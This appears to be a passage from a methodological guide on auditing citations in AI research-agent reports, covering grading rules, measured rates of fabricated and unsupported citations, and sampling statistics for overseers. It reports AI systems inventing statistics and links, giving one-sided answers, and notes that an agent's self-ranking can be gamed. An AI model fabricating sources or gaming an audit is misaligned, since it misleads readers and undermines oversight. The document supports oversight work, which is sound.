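A source is irrelevant if it doesn't address the specific claim, even if it is on the same general subject. A claim is overstated if its source is relevant but supports only a weaker version of it. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which tests programs that audit scientific papers, planted errors of both kinds. One was a sentence about robust loss functions that cited a paper on loss correction, a different technique. Others presented an unmeasured mechanism as confirmed, or extended a result from one dataset to two. None of these errors changed a number, so a grader who only checked that numbers matched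 would have missed them.

Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim it is cited for. A council press release is good evidence of what the council announced, but not of what happened to traffic. The grader checks whether the evidence originates in the source, whether the source is still current, and whether its author has a stake in the answer. Checking that a source is current includes checking whether it has been retracted. Rasheed and colleagues note that investigations of fraudulent papers at the publisher Hindawi had led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024.

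If a paywall blocks the page, the grader should count the pair separately, as neither a pass nor a fail. If a claim combines several sources, the grader should also judge them together, as described earlier. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that grading each citation alone understates accuracy when no single source covers the whole claim.

### Grading the Eastmere sentence

The original sentence read: "Free buses cut car traffic in the centre of Eastmere by 18% in their first year (A, B, C)."

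Document A, the council's evaluation, exists, opens and is the work the citation names. It addresses car traffic in the centre but covers only weekday mornings, so the citation is graded "overstated". The grader should also write down what A does support, since this shows how to correct the sentence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses an automated evaluator that works similarly and returns each finding with the scope it supports.

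Document B, the newspaper story, says that free buses have cut traffic in the centre by 18%. That matches the claim, so B passes on support. But B is an unfit source because the reporter took the figure from the council's press release.

Document C, the magazine article, is the borderline case. Suppose it says that traffic "fell by 18% after buses became free". One grader takes this as support and gives C the same grade as B. Another chooses "overstated", because the claim is that the buses cut traffic and the article says only that traffic fell afterwards. Traffic may have fallen because petrol prices rose or roadworks closed a street. The second grader is right, because the question is whether the source supports the claim as worded. The disagreement does little harm here, since C fails under either grade. It would matter much more if the magazine had done its own traffic count, because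 the first grader would then have passed C.

Two people should first grade the same pairs independently, copying out the passage behind each verdict. Where they disagree, comparing passages will resolve some cases, because one grader may have missed a sentence. A third person decides the rest, and the graders add each decision to their written rules. The rule from document C would be that a causal claim needs a source that attributes the change to that cause. If the third person can't decide, the claim is probably ambiguous and should go back for rewriting.

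Hirsch and colleagues used this arrangement to check 50 sentences from research agents. Two annotators graded each sentence after an orientation session and practice tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. Before the third stepped in, agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is large when most citations pass. Two graders who each pass 80% of pairs at random would agree on 68% of them. If graders with that pass rate agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

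A citation failure rate can depend heavily on how partial support is graded. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, an automated judge found that about 13% of citations had a real identifier that led to the wrong paper. Another 28% only partly supported their claims. Counting partial support as a failure raises the failure rate from about 13% to over 40%.

### Fabricated citations and dead links

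Rao and colleagues published the largest measurement of dead and invented links in April 2026. They tested about 220,000 addresses from 13 commercial models and research agents. Ten of these had answered the same set of 100 research questions:

| | Links per question | Did not open | Did not open and had no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
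| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with web search | 3.0–24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once worked, while most of those from Gemini's had apparently never existed. The archive had no copy of any dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, which suggests that those models made up every one. In a separate test on expert questions, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links that were dead varied by subject, from 4% in mathematics to 17% in healthcare.

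Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high. The archive is incomplete, and a real page that has since gone dead counts as hallucinated if the archive never saved it. Some of the stale links may also have worked when the agent cited them, since the researchers tested reports that others had collected earlier.

Several newer systems rarely invent sources. Five of the seven agents in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026), including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fabricated no citations. *BizSage* (September 2026) reports no fabrications among 894 citations by the system it introduces, and only five by a rival, InternAgent-1.5. But about 40% of InternAgent's real citations came from unrelated fields, a problem that an audit would miss if it checked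 only whether sources exist.

Figures from early 2025 are much worse and now mainly of historical interest. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported in March 2025 that 200 prompts to xAI's Grok 3 produced 154 citations that led to error pages. Its best-known result is that eight AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Each query gave the tool an excerpt from a news article and asked it to identify the article. That is a different task from writing a cited report, so the 60% figure is not a rate of bad citations.

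### How often the source supports the claim

Citations fail much more often on the later questions. In scores that Onweller and colleagues published in May 2026, GPT-5.4 got 100% for working links, 94% for relevant pages and 48% for pages that supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on support, got 99%, 96% and 77%.

One explanation, from Rasheed and colleagues, is that search tools for language models often rank documents by how similar their content is to the query. A paper showing that a treatment relieves a symptom and a paper showing that it does not both rank highly because they cover the same topic, and the ranking doesn't indicate which result each paper found. In one of their examples, the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

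Other researchers have measured support with different rules. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called FACT, in which a language model extracts each statement with the URL it cites, merges duplicates, and judges whether the page supports the statement. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares statements with cited pages for 303 questions, more than half of them about public debates. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, instead scores reports against checklists written by experts.

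| Study | Systems and date | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four research agents, published June 2025 | Citations that support their statement | 78–90% |
| DeepTRACE | Five research agents, August 2025 | Citations that support their statement | 50–79% |
| *DRACO* | Seven systems, February 2026 | Weighted checklist score for citing primary sources | 42–65% |
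| Onweller and colleagues | 11 frontier models, May 2026 | Citations that support their claim | 39–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source agents, August 2026 | Claims needing a citation that have adequate support | 7–59% |

Two of these ranges appear elsewhere in slightly different forms. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues give DeepTRACE's range as 40–80%. The low end seems to come from Gemini, which scores 50.3% in their results table but 40.3% in their text. Rao and colleagues summarise the FACT results as 78–94%. The 94% comes from Claude models with web search, not from a research agent, and the range omits three of Perplexity's search models, which scored between 39% and 74%.

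The table can't show whether citations have improved or worsened since 2025, because the same product can get very different scores in different studies. Perplexity's research agent scored 90% with FACT and 58% in DeepTRACE, Gemini's scored 81% and 50%, and OpenAI's scored 78% and 79%. OpenAI's agent ranked last of the three with FACT and first in DeepTRACE. The two studies used different questions, automated judges and dates, and OpenAI had moved to a new model in between.

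Counting rules also affect scores. Onweller and colleagues use two that lower them. The first applies a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so an agent loses marks on the earlier sentences if the link was intended only for the last one. The second fails any pair the judge is uncertain about. Under FACT, *DeepResearch Bench* gives an accuracy of zero to any task for which the agent produced no citable statements.

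Dead links also make the FACT scores harder to interpret. Gemini's 81% score and the 18.5% of its links that did not open come from tests on the same 100 questions. If the 81% covers only pages that loaded, about two-thirds of all its citations both opened and supported their statement (0.815 × 0.81 = 0.66).

### Bad citations and missing ones

The lowest figure from Hirsch and colleagues, 7%, is for a system whose errors were nearly all invented claims. Their other two figures are low partly because they use a different definition. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that have adequate support. In a report with 20 such claims, ten might have one citation each, nine of them good, while the other ten have none. Precision would then be 90% and recall 45%.

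In one experiment, Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q's reports had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. A developer or critic could make AI-Q look better or worse by quoting only one of these figures.

A very low citation score can mean that an agent hardly cites anything. *DREAM* (2026) gave one open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a citation integrity score of under 5 out of 100, mainly because it rarely tied its claims to specific sources. Yet it had the best factuality score of the three agents tested. Scoring whole answers instead of individual statements can also make a system's citations look worse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

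The best system's 65% on DRACO is a score for meeting citation criteria, not the share of its citations that held up. Experts wrote criteria for each task about citing primary sources, a language model decided which ones a report met, and the score weights them by importance. Perplexity's own agent came first. It also ranked first with other judges, but its overall score, which covers more than citations, ranged from 50% to 76%, so the ranking seems more reliable than the percentage.

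Automated judges produced most of the figures in this section, and they make mistakes, particularly when judging whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that none of eight judges was clearly better than the others at this.

### Where the errors start

As the previous section described, most of AI-Q's errors began with its orchestrator, the coordinating agent. Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in two other research systems. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the agent that writes the chapters each caused about half of the errors. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers could not open, instead of the documents behind them. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the orchestrator caused all the errors. Typically, it invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did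 not contain it.

Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in under 1% to 15% of the sentences or extracts tested, compared with 62% for AI-Q's summaries of several documents at once. If an early component makes up a claim, later ones may copy it along with its citation. The final report can then misrepresent a source even though the agent that wrote it followed its notes exactly.

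Hirsch and colleagues also told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. This instruction raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6%, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could explain some of the gain.

### Models released since mid-2026

Tests of the newest models cover narrower tasks than writing a full research report. CompareDR includes reports by ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6, but its evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, so it doesn't measure how often citations fail.

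The clearest evidence concerns overstatement. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) tests whether models can tell when a research question is still open. In one experiment, the researchers gave six systems a set of papers, and the systems described 38 as near matches for the question. Independent checks rejected 26 of those descriptions (68%, with a wide confidence interval of 38% to 100%). Elsewhere in the study, OpenAI's Astra and Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet called 18–24% of papers in a less closely related group near matches. All these papers existed, so a check for fabrication would have found nothing wrong.

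An overstated citation does not always invalidate the answer. In 58–90% of these errors, depending on the system, the answer also acknowledged that the question was still open. Answers in *OpenBioRQ* that cited a wrong paper were about as likely as others to meet the benchmark's standard for grounding their reasoning in evidence. Of the answers that met the standard despite citing a wrong paper, 73% also cited a source that supported them.

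Citations are much more reliable when a system searches for sources than when it answers from memory. *MagTrace* (2026), also from November, had an agent find published evidence about the magnetic properties of materials. Its citation score, which requires the cited paper to exist, be eligible and support the claim, was 0.87 for the full agent, 0.81 with a single search, and 0.43 when a model answered from memory. Where the abstract was readable, it contradicted the claim in 7% of the full agent's citations, 5% of those from a single search and 17% of those from memory. When the system searched, failed citations more often had abstracts that did not address the claim than abstracts that contradicted it.

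Newer models can also quote accurately. *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) asked models to back clinical claims with exact quotations. About 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims and all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's came with a quotation that matched the source word for word, compared with between 50% and 60% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. A matching quotation shows that the passage exists, but the grader still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

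### Do longer lists have better citations?

Across systems, there is little sign that citation accuracy varies with the number of citations. Among the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested, the correlation between the number of supporting citations per task and citation accuracy works out at 0.11. For the five research agents in DeepTRACE, the correlation between source count and accuracy is 0.20, or 0.08 using the lower figure for Gemini. With so few systems, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

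Rao and colleagues' data do not consistently support their conclusion that links are, if anything, less reliable when a system gives more of them. GPT-5.1 gave more than four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its share of dead links was twice as high. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer links than GPT-5.1 and had a slightly higher share of dead ones. OpenAI Deep Research cited about ten times as many pages as one of OpenAI's small search models, but its rate of apparently invented addresses was less than half as high.

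Frequent citation doesn't ensure that more claims have support either. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compares systems that write literature surveys. SurveyForge averaged 0.31 citations per sentence and supported 50% of its claims, while DeepSurvey averaged 0.29 and supported 63%. The most favourable result for long reports is in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus*, the August study of seven agents, where longer reports tended to have more accurate data (a correlation of 0.51). With only seven agents, that correlation could easily be chance, and it involves the length of reports, not the number of sources they cite.

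None of these comparisons can separate the effect of source count from other differences between systems. An overseer would learn more from a study that collected many reports by one agent on the same questions and measured both the length of the source lists and the truth of the claims. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Singha Roy and colleagues came closest with their correlation of 0.03 within a single system, but they measured overstatement of sources, not truth.

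Onweller and colleagues provide the best evidence about cause, because they varied how much the same two models could search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. (The average fall of 42% in the previous section is in percentage points.) Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The experiment did not directly vary the number of sources, and longer searches may have led the models to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

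Even if accuracy stays the same, a longer list contains more errors. At 80% accuracy, a report with 10 pairs has about two bad ones, and a report with 60 has about 12.

### What perfect citations still miss

Suppose the Eastmere report says only that weekday-morning traffic was 18% lower, and every citation passes. The report can still leave out the university's sensor data, which showed a fall of 6%. A grader who only checks claims against their cited sources would miss this omission.

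An answer can cite its sources accurately and still be one-sided. OpenAI's agent had the most accurate citations in DeepTRACE, but on 55% of debate questions it did not include statements from both sides. It could also take opposite sides of the same debate, depending on which side the question favored. Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode gave one-sided answers to 95% of debate questions.

Omission is a problem for factual research too. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus* asked its seven agents for up to 20 early papers on how a heart protein binds calcium. Even the best agent missed about half of the references experts chose, although most agents invented nothing. CLAIMPROBE, the audit described in the previous section, also found that strong systems left out key evidence. To find omissions, the grader has to search independently or compare the report with an expert's list.

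The sources can also be wrong. The council may have miscounted its cars, and scientific papers now contain invented references of their own. *MuninAI* cites an estimate of about 146,000 hallucinated citations in preprints and journal articles from 2025. An agent that accurately reports what such a paper says can repeat a claim that nobody ever established. So could an agent that cited one of the trade publications that repeated KPMG's case studies. Its citation would pass a check for support, and the grader would find the problem only by checking where the publication got its information.

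## How many citations to sample, and what a clean sample shows

At five minutes per pair, grading every citation in a report with 120 claim-citation pairs takes ten hours. A sampled source audit takes less time because the overseer grades a random sample of the pairs and infers the state of the rest. How much the overseer can learn from a sample depends on how many pairs they check, how long the report is, and what they want to know.

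### Drawing the sample

A sound audit goes in this order:

1. The overseer writes down which grades count as failures, how many pairs to check, and how many failures to tolerate.
2. The agent finishes the report, and nobody changes it afterwards.
3. The overseer numbers every claim-citation pair and has a computer draw the chosen number at random, without repeats.
4. Graders take each drawn pair through the six questions in the previous section.
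5. The overseer accepts or rejects the report by the rule from step 1.

The sample is drawn after the report is final so that nobody can take extra care over the pairs that will be checked. It has to be random because people who choose what to check tend to check least where they already agree, as users of answer engines did.

Setting the rule first stops the overseer from adjusting it to suit the result. As the previous section showed, counting partial support as a failure can triple a failure rate, so an overseer who decides whether to count it after seeing the results can pass or fail almost any report. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, recommend declaring the whole specification before the audit, including what evidence counts and how much risk is tolerable. If two auditors then reach different verdicts, they can tell whether they disagreed about the report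 or used different rules.

Pairs whose sources are behind paywalls stay in the sample and are counted separately. Replacing them with pairs that are easier to open would make the sample unrepresentative. If 26 of 30 pairs pass and the other four can't be opened, the failure rate in the sample is between 0% and 13%.

### The chance that a bad report passes

Suppose a report has *n* pairs, *f* of them bad, and the overseer checks *b*. Write C(*n*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* pairs from *n*. Every choice is equally likely, and C(*n* − *f*, *b*) of them contain only good pairs. So the chance that the audit finds nothing wrong is:

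P(no failures found) = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*)

Multiplying the probabilities for each check gives the same number. With 120 pairs and 6 bad ones, the first check misses the bad pairs with probability 114/120, the second with probability 113/119, and so on. The product after ten checks is 0.59, so an overseer who spends 50 minutes checking this report will find nothing wrong 59% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one bad pair takes 47 checks, or almost four hours.

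This table gives the chance of finding nothing wrong in a report with 120 pairs:

| Bad pairs | 10 checks | 30 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 59% | 17% | 1.4% |
| 24 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The bottom row is for an agent whose citations hold up 80% of the time, which is near the top of the range that recent studies report. Ten checks usually find at least one bad pair in such a report. If only one pair is bad, it is much harder to find, because the chance of finding it equals the share of pairs checked. The overseer would have to check 114 of the 120 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

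These figures assume that graders recognise every bad pair they check. If they miss a quarter of them, the 59% rises to 67%. The next section covers graders who make mistakes.

### The predictive value of a pass

An overseer whose sample came back clean still can't be sure the report is reliable. They need to know the probability that it is reliable, given that it passed. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this the predictive value of a pass.

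In their model, a report is either reliable, with no bad claims, or unreliable, with exactly *f* of them. Let *p* be the probability that it is reliable before the audit, and *q* the chance that an unreliable report passes, from the formula above. A reliable report always passes. Reports that pass are therefore of two kinds: reliable ones, with probability *p*, and unreliable ones that got through, with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*. Bayes' rule gives the share that are reliable:

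predictive value of a pass = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

A clean sample multiplies the odds that a report is reliable by 1/*q*. This is a Bayes factor, like the one for a long source list in the first section. Suppose a report has 120 pairs, 6 of which are bad if the report is unreliable. Ten clean checks multiply the odds by only 1.7, while 47 multiply them by about 21.

| Probability of being reliable before the audit | After 10 clean checks | After 47 clean checks |
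|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 84% |
| 50% | 63% | 96% |
| 80% | 87% | 99% |

After ten clean checks, the overseer's conclusion still depends mostly on what they believed beforehand, so an overseer who distrusted the agent should still distrust it.

### Adding good citations makes a pass worth less

Bańka and Chudziak's main result concerns length. They suppose that an unreliable report has two bad claims, that the overseer always checks five claims, and that the prior odds are even. The report then grows by adding claims that are all well supported. The formula gives:

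| Claims in the report | Share checked | Unreliable reports that pass | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 25% | 55% | 0.64 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 0.57 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 0.53 |

At 80 claims, passing the audit raises the overseer's confidence in the report only from 50% to 53%. Yet the share of all reports that pass rises from 61% to 94%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the agent was improving, when it had just added true statements around the same two errors.

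The formula can also be solved for the smallest number of checks that reaches a chosen predictive value. For a value of 0.8, the overseer must check 5 claims in a 10-claim report and 40 in an 80-claim report. For 0.9, the numbers are 7 and 53. In long reports, the chance of a bad report passing is about e^(−*bf*/*n*), so if *n* doubles while *f* stays the same, *b* must roughly double to keep that chance the same.

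The right target depends on the stakes. If an overseer gains *V* by accepting a reliable report and loses *L* by accepting an unreliable one, accepting is worthwhile on average when the predictive value is at least *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). If *L* is four times *V*, the target is 0.8. With 80 claims and two possible errors, reaching that target requires reading half the report's citations.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on sets of claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported by evidence or not. They built 1,000 sets for each configuration and type and ran 20 random audits on each. The results matched the formula closely, with a predictive value of 0.820 at 10 claims and 0.532 at 80.

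This experiment is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers decided how many bad claims went into each set, drew the sample at random, and used the existing labels as a perfect checker. The results therefore had to match the formula, whatever the claims were about. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but can't show whether real reports resemble the model. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that real claims differ in importance and that errors may be correlated.

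The model also defines a reliable report as one with no bad pairs, which is too strict for current agents. If each pair had an independent 80% chance of being good, only about one in 650,000 reports with 60 pairs would meet that definition. A 50% starting probability that a report is reliable would therefore be far too high.

### Allowing for a few failures

Most overseers would find it more useful to ask whether a report has a tolerable number of bad citations. Suppose 2 bad pairs out of 120 would be acceptable and 24 would not, and the two kinds of report are equally common.

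| Rule | Acceptable reports that pass | Unacceptable reports that pass | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks, no failures allowed | 84% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 20 checks, no failures allowed | 69% | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| 20 checks, one failure allowed | 97% | 5% | 0.95 |

(To allow one failure, add the chance of finding exactly one bad pair, which is *f* × C(*n* − *f*, *b* − 1) ÷ C(*n*, *b*).)

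Doubling the number of checks without allowing any failures rejects nearly all of the unacceptable reports, but also almost a third of the acceptable ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same trade-off when a person decides whether to accept a claim by questioning a language model and checking details of its answers. Each added check lowers both the guaranteed limit on wrong acceptances and the guaranteed rate of right ones. The review must therefore be long enough to keep wrong acceptances rare and short enough to keep right ones likely.

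Allowing one failure in 20 checks is the best of the three rules for most purposes, but it is designed to stop reports with 24 bad pairs. A report with six would pass 74% of the time. An overseer who can't tolerate six bad pairs needs a larger sample, and should decide on it before looking at any results.

### Finding errors or estimating a rate

So far the overseer has been looking for a fixed number of errors, which takes more checks as the report gets longer. But the number of checks needed to estimate what share of citations are bad levels off for long lists. The table compares the two tasks. The middle column gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of six bad pairs. The last column gives the number needed to estimate the share of bad pairs to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever that share is.

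| Pairs in the list | Checks to find one of six bad pairs | Checks to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 47 | 92 |
| 1,200 | 471 | 292 |
| 8,482 | about 3,330 | 368 |
| 1,000,000 | about 393,000 | 385 |

The third row comes from *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), in which a language model screened 8,482 potential sources for a literature review. The researchers compared its votes with their own on a random sample of 368. For a million sources, they would have needed a sample only 17 larger.

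The same sample of 368 sources is enough to measure the model's overall agreement with the researchers. But the model voted to include only 11 of them, so the sample reveals much less about how well it chooses the few sources that end up in the review. Similarly, an overseer can establish that about 2% of an agent's citations are bad after seeing only a handful of bad ones.

Estimating a single report's failure rate precisely would take 92 checks, which is most of the list, so overseers will usually have to settle for an upper limit. If 30 random checks turn up no failures, the failure rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, because if 10% of a very long list were bad, all 30 checks would pass with a probability of only 0.9³⁰, or 4%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks.

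The limit is slightly lower for short lists, since 30 checks cover a larger share of them. For 120 pairs, a clean sample of 30 rules out ten or more bad pairs, which leaves up to nine, or 7.5%. For 1,200 pairs, it leaves up to 112, or 9.3%. The limit on the error rate barely changes, so a clean sample of 30 can be reassuring about an agent's error rate but still leave a worrying number of possible errors in a long report.

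People often read more into a clean sample than this. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help produce the answer key for a test of software that extracts information from clinical trial plans. Two experts agreed with the model on all 24 randomly chosen items they reviewed, and on 35 of the 40 items about which the model was least confident. The paper concludes that the answer key is about as accurate as one made entirely by two people working independently.

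But finding no errors in 24 checks only puts the error rate below about 12%. The random sample also excluded the 40 least certain items, where the experts had found an error rate of about 12%. The answer key may be excellent, but this sample can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%.

### Checking some pairs more than others

A uniform sample is as likely to include a minor detail, such as the date a bus company was founded, as the figure on which the recommendation depends. An overseer can instead divide the pairs into groups, called strata, and decide how many to check in each.

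Suppose that 20 of the report's 120 pairs support its conclusion and the other 100 are background. One of the 20 key pairs is bad, and so are five of the 100 background pairs. The overseer can check 30 pairs.

| Scheme | Key pairs checked | Other pairs checked | Chance of finding the bad key pair | Chance of finding any other bad pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 5 | about 25 | 25% | 77% |
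| Stratified in proportion to size | 5 | 25 | 25% | 77% |
| Weighted five to one | 15 | 15 | 75% | 56% |
| All key pairs first | 20 | 10 | 100% | 42% |

Checking all the key pairs first works well for someone about to act on the report. A uniform or proportional sample works better for an overseer who scores whole reports in training, for the reason given earlier.

Huang and colleagues selected about 40 claims per report for experts to check, based on importance and risk. They graded each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the report's argument would collapse without it). In their example, 40% of the checks go to level 5, 35% to level 4, 20% to level 3, 5% to level 2 and none to level 1. Within each level, they were more likely to draw claims that an automated checker had doubted. This is a good way to find consequential errors, but the failure rate in the sample doesn't estimate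 the failure rate of the whole report, because the sampling favors claims that are likely to fail.

Weighting can correct for this. Suppose the overseer checks 15 of the 20 key pairs and finds three bad, then checks 15 of the 100 others and finds one bad. Each bad key pair stands for 20/15 pairs in the report, and the other bad pair stands for 100/15. The estimate is 4 + 6.7, or about 11 bad pairs out of 120, which is 9%. Without weighting, four bad pairs in 30 checks would give 13%. Weighting can't help with a group that was never sampled, like the claims at level 1.

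*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a weighted audit of the answer keys for a test in which language models write database queries. An earlier review had flagged 73 keys as probably wrong. Human auditors checked all 73, plus 40 drawn at random from the 130 that the review had examined but not flagged, and 40 from the 305 that it had no reason to examine. The researchers fixed the decision rule and its thresholds before anyone labelled any keys.

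The share of defective keys was estimated at 12.2% to 22.8%. Three-quarters of the variance in that estimate came from the 305 that the review had never examined, so a few more checks there would have narrowed the range more than anything else. The pairs nobody suspects are often the ones an overseer knows least about, which is a reason not to skip them.

In experiments reported in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), how the checks were divided among groups mattered more than how cleverly the groups were drawn. The researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence. They then simulated thousands of audits, each using 200 answers to estimate the model's accuracy, which was actually 80.5%.

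| Division of the 200 checks | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equal number for each group | 4.56 |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 |
| Neyman allocation | 2.41 |

Checking equal numbers of answers from each group did badly because most answers were in one or two groups, so the small groups got too many checks. Neyman allocation gives each group a number of checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results, √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), where *θ* is the share of good answers. A group in which half the answers are wrong gets more than twice as many checks per answer as one in which 5% are wrong, because its results are harder to predict. Neyman allocation gained almost nothing here, and it requires failure rates that are unknown before the audit. Choi and colleagues therefore describe a version that first checks ten answers in each group, then uses those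 results to allocate the rest.

Without any grouping, the typical error would have been about 2.8 points, so dividing the sample badly was much worse than not dividing it, and dividing it well helped only a little. The method's estimate stays unbiased even if the model's stated confidence is inaccurate, because the checks within each group are random. Inaccurate confidence scores only make the grouping less useful.

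Financial auditors use a more flexible version, in which each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to the damage it could do. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), auditors commonly use an account's reported dollar value as the upper limit on its error. The method suits financial records because most contain little or no error and a few contain very large errors. Bad citations probably follow a similar pattern, with most leaving a report's conclusion unchanged and an occasional one overturning it.

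Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, simulated audits to estimate what share of a company's money was misstated, to within a range five percentage points wide. Drawing transactions in proportion to their value took far fewer checks than drawing them uniformly, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. One basic form of uniform sampling had to check every transaction.

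Shekhar and colleagues also let the auditor use an AI system's guess about each transaction without knowing how good the guesses are. Their method compares the guesses with the auditor's findings as the audit proceeds, and relies on the guesses only to the extent that they correlate with the findings. If the guesses are useless, the method eventually stops using them. An overseer could use an automated citation checker in the same way.

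A claim has no dollar value, so the overseer should choose the citation weights before grading. The overseer should not rely entirely on the agent's own ranking, which is easy to game.

Even a well-weighted sample of pairs can miss an error that isn't in any single pair. In an invented example from Qian and Ge, a report states that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, against 52.3 for an older one. Both scores are correct, but they come from different versions of the test, so the 5.8-point difference doesn't show that the new method is better. An auditor who drew either score would pass it. In the example, comparing the two test settings takes about three seconds, whereas rerunning the new method takes about 40 minutes of computing and would only confirm the 58.1. The overseer should therefore set aside a few checks for steps that combine several claims.

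### Stopping early

If the rule rejects a report at the first failure, the overseer can stop there, because later checks can't change the decision. With 24 bad pairs out of 120, the first one turns up after about five checks on average, so the worst reports take the least time. But one failure in five checks doesn't show that 20% of the citations are bad, because stopping at a failure tends to make the rate look higher than it is.

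Other kinds of early stopping are more dangerous. Suppose an overseer checks ten pairs, finds a bad one, and draws a fresh ten in case it was a fluke. A report with 6 bad pairs out of 120 passes a single sample of ten 59% of the time, but with a second chance it passes 83% of the time. An overseer who watches the results and stops whenever they look good enough has the same problem, though it is less obvious.

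*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a method that lets an overseer look at the results after every check and stop at any point, for any reason, without invalidating the result. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. In one of the paper's examples, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and 61 draws are enough to conclude that most of the balls are green.

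To build the sequence, the overseer starts with a working prior, which gives some probability to every possible number of bad pairs. After each check, the overseer updates those probabilities using Bayes' rule. A number drops out of the interval once its probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. The guarantee holds even if the working prior is badly wrong, but the intervals will be wider.

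If every check comes back clean, this rule simplifies. The overseer can rule out *f* bad pairs once the chance of missing them all, from the formula at the start of this section, falls to 5% of the probability that the working prior gave to a clean run. For the report with 120 pairs, ruling out six or more bad ones takes:

- 47 checks if the overseer fixes the number in advance
- 54 if they can stop at any time, with a working prior that puts half its weight on no bad pairs and spreads the rest evenly
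- 84 if they can stop at any time, with a working prior that treats every number of bad pairs from 0 to 120 as equally likely

Being able to stop at will is worth seven extra checks, but not 37. For one report with a small budget, fixing the number of checks in advance is simpler. Confidence sequences make more sense for monitoring an agent continuously, where the overseer has no natural point at which to stop and look.

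### Pooling reports from one agent

A hospital or a developer may see hundreds of reports from the same agent. Pooling the reports' citations makes a precise estimate practical, because a few hundred checks are enough however long the combined list is.

The checks should come from many reports, because errors tend to cluster. If an agent misreads one source early in a search, it may repeat the mistake throughout that report. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the report, not the claim, as the independent unit when they tested their results. To see how much the results varied, they drew 15 reports at random from their 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. They repeated this 20,000 times. Their experts' accuracy rose by 4.9 points in the last round of review, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9.

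Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect. If the overseer checks *m* pairs in each report, and results within a report have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

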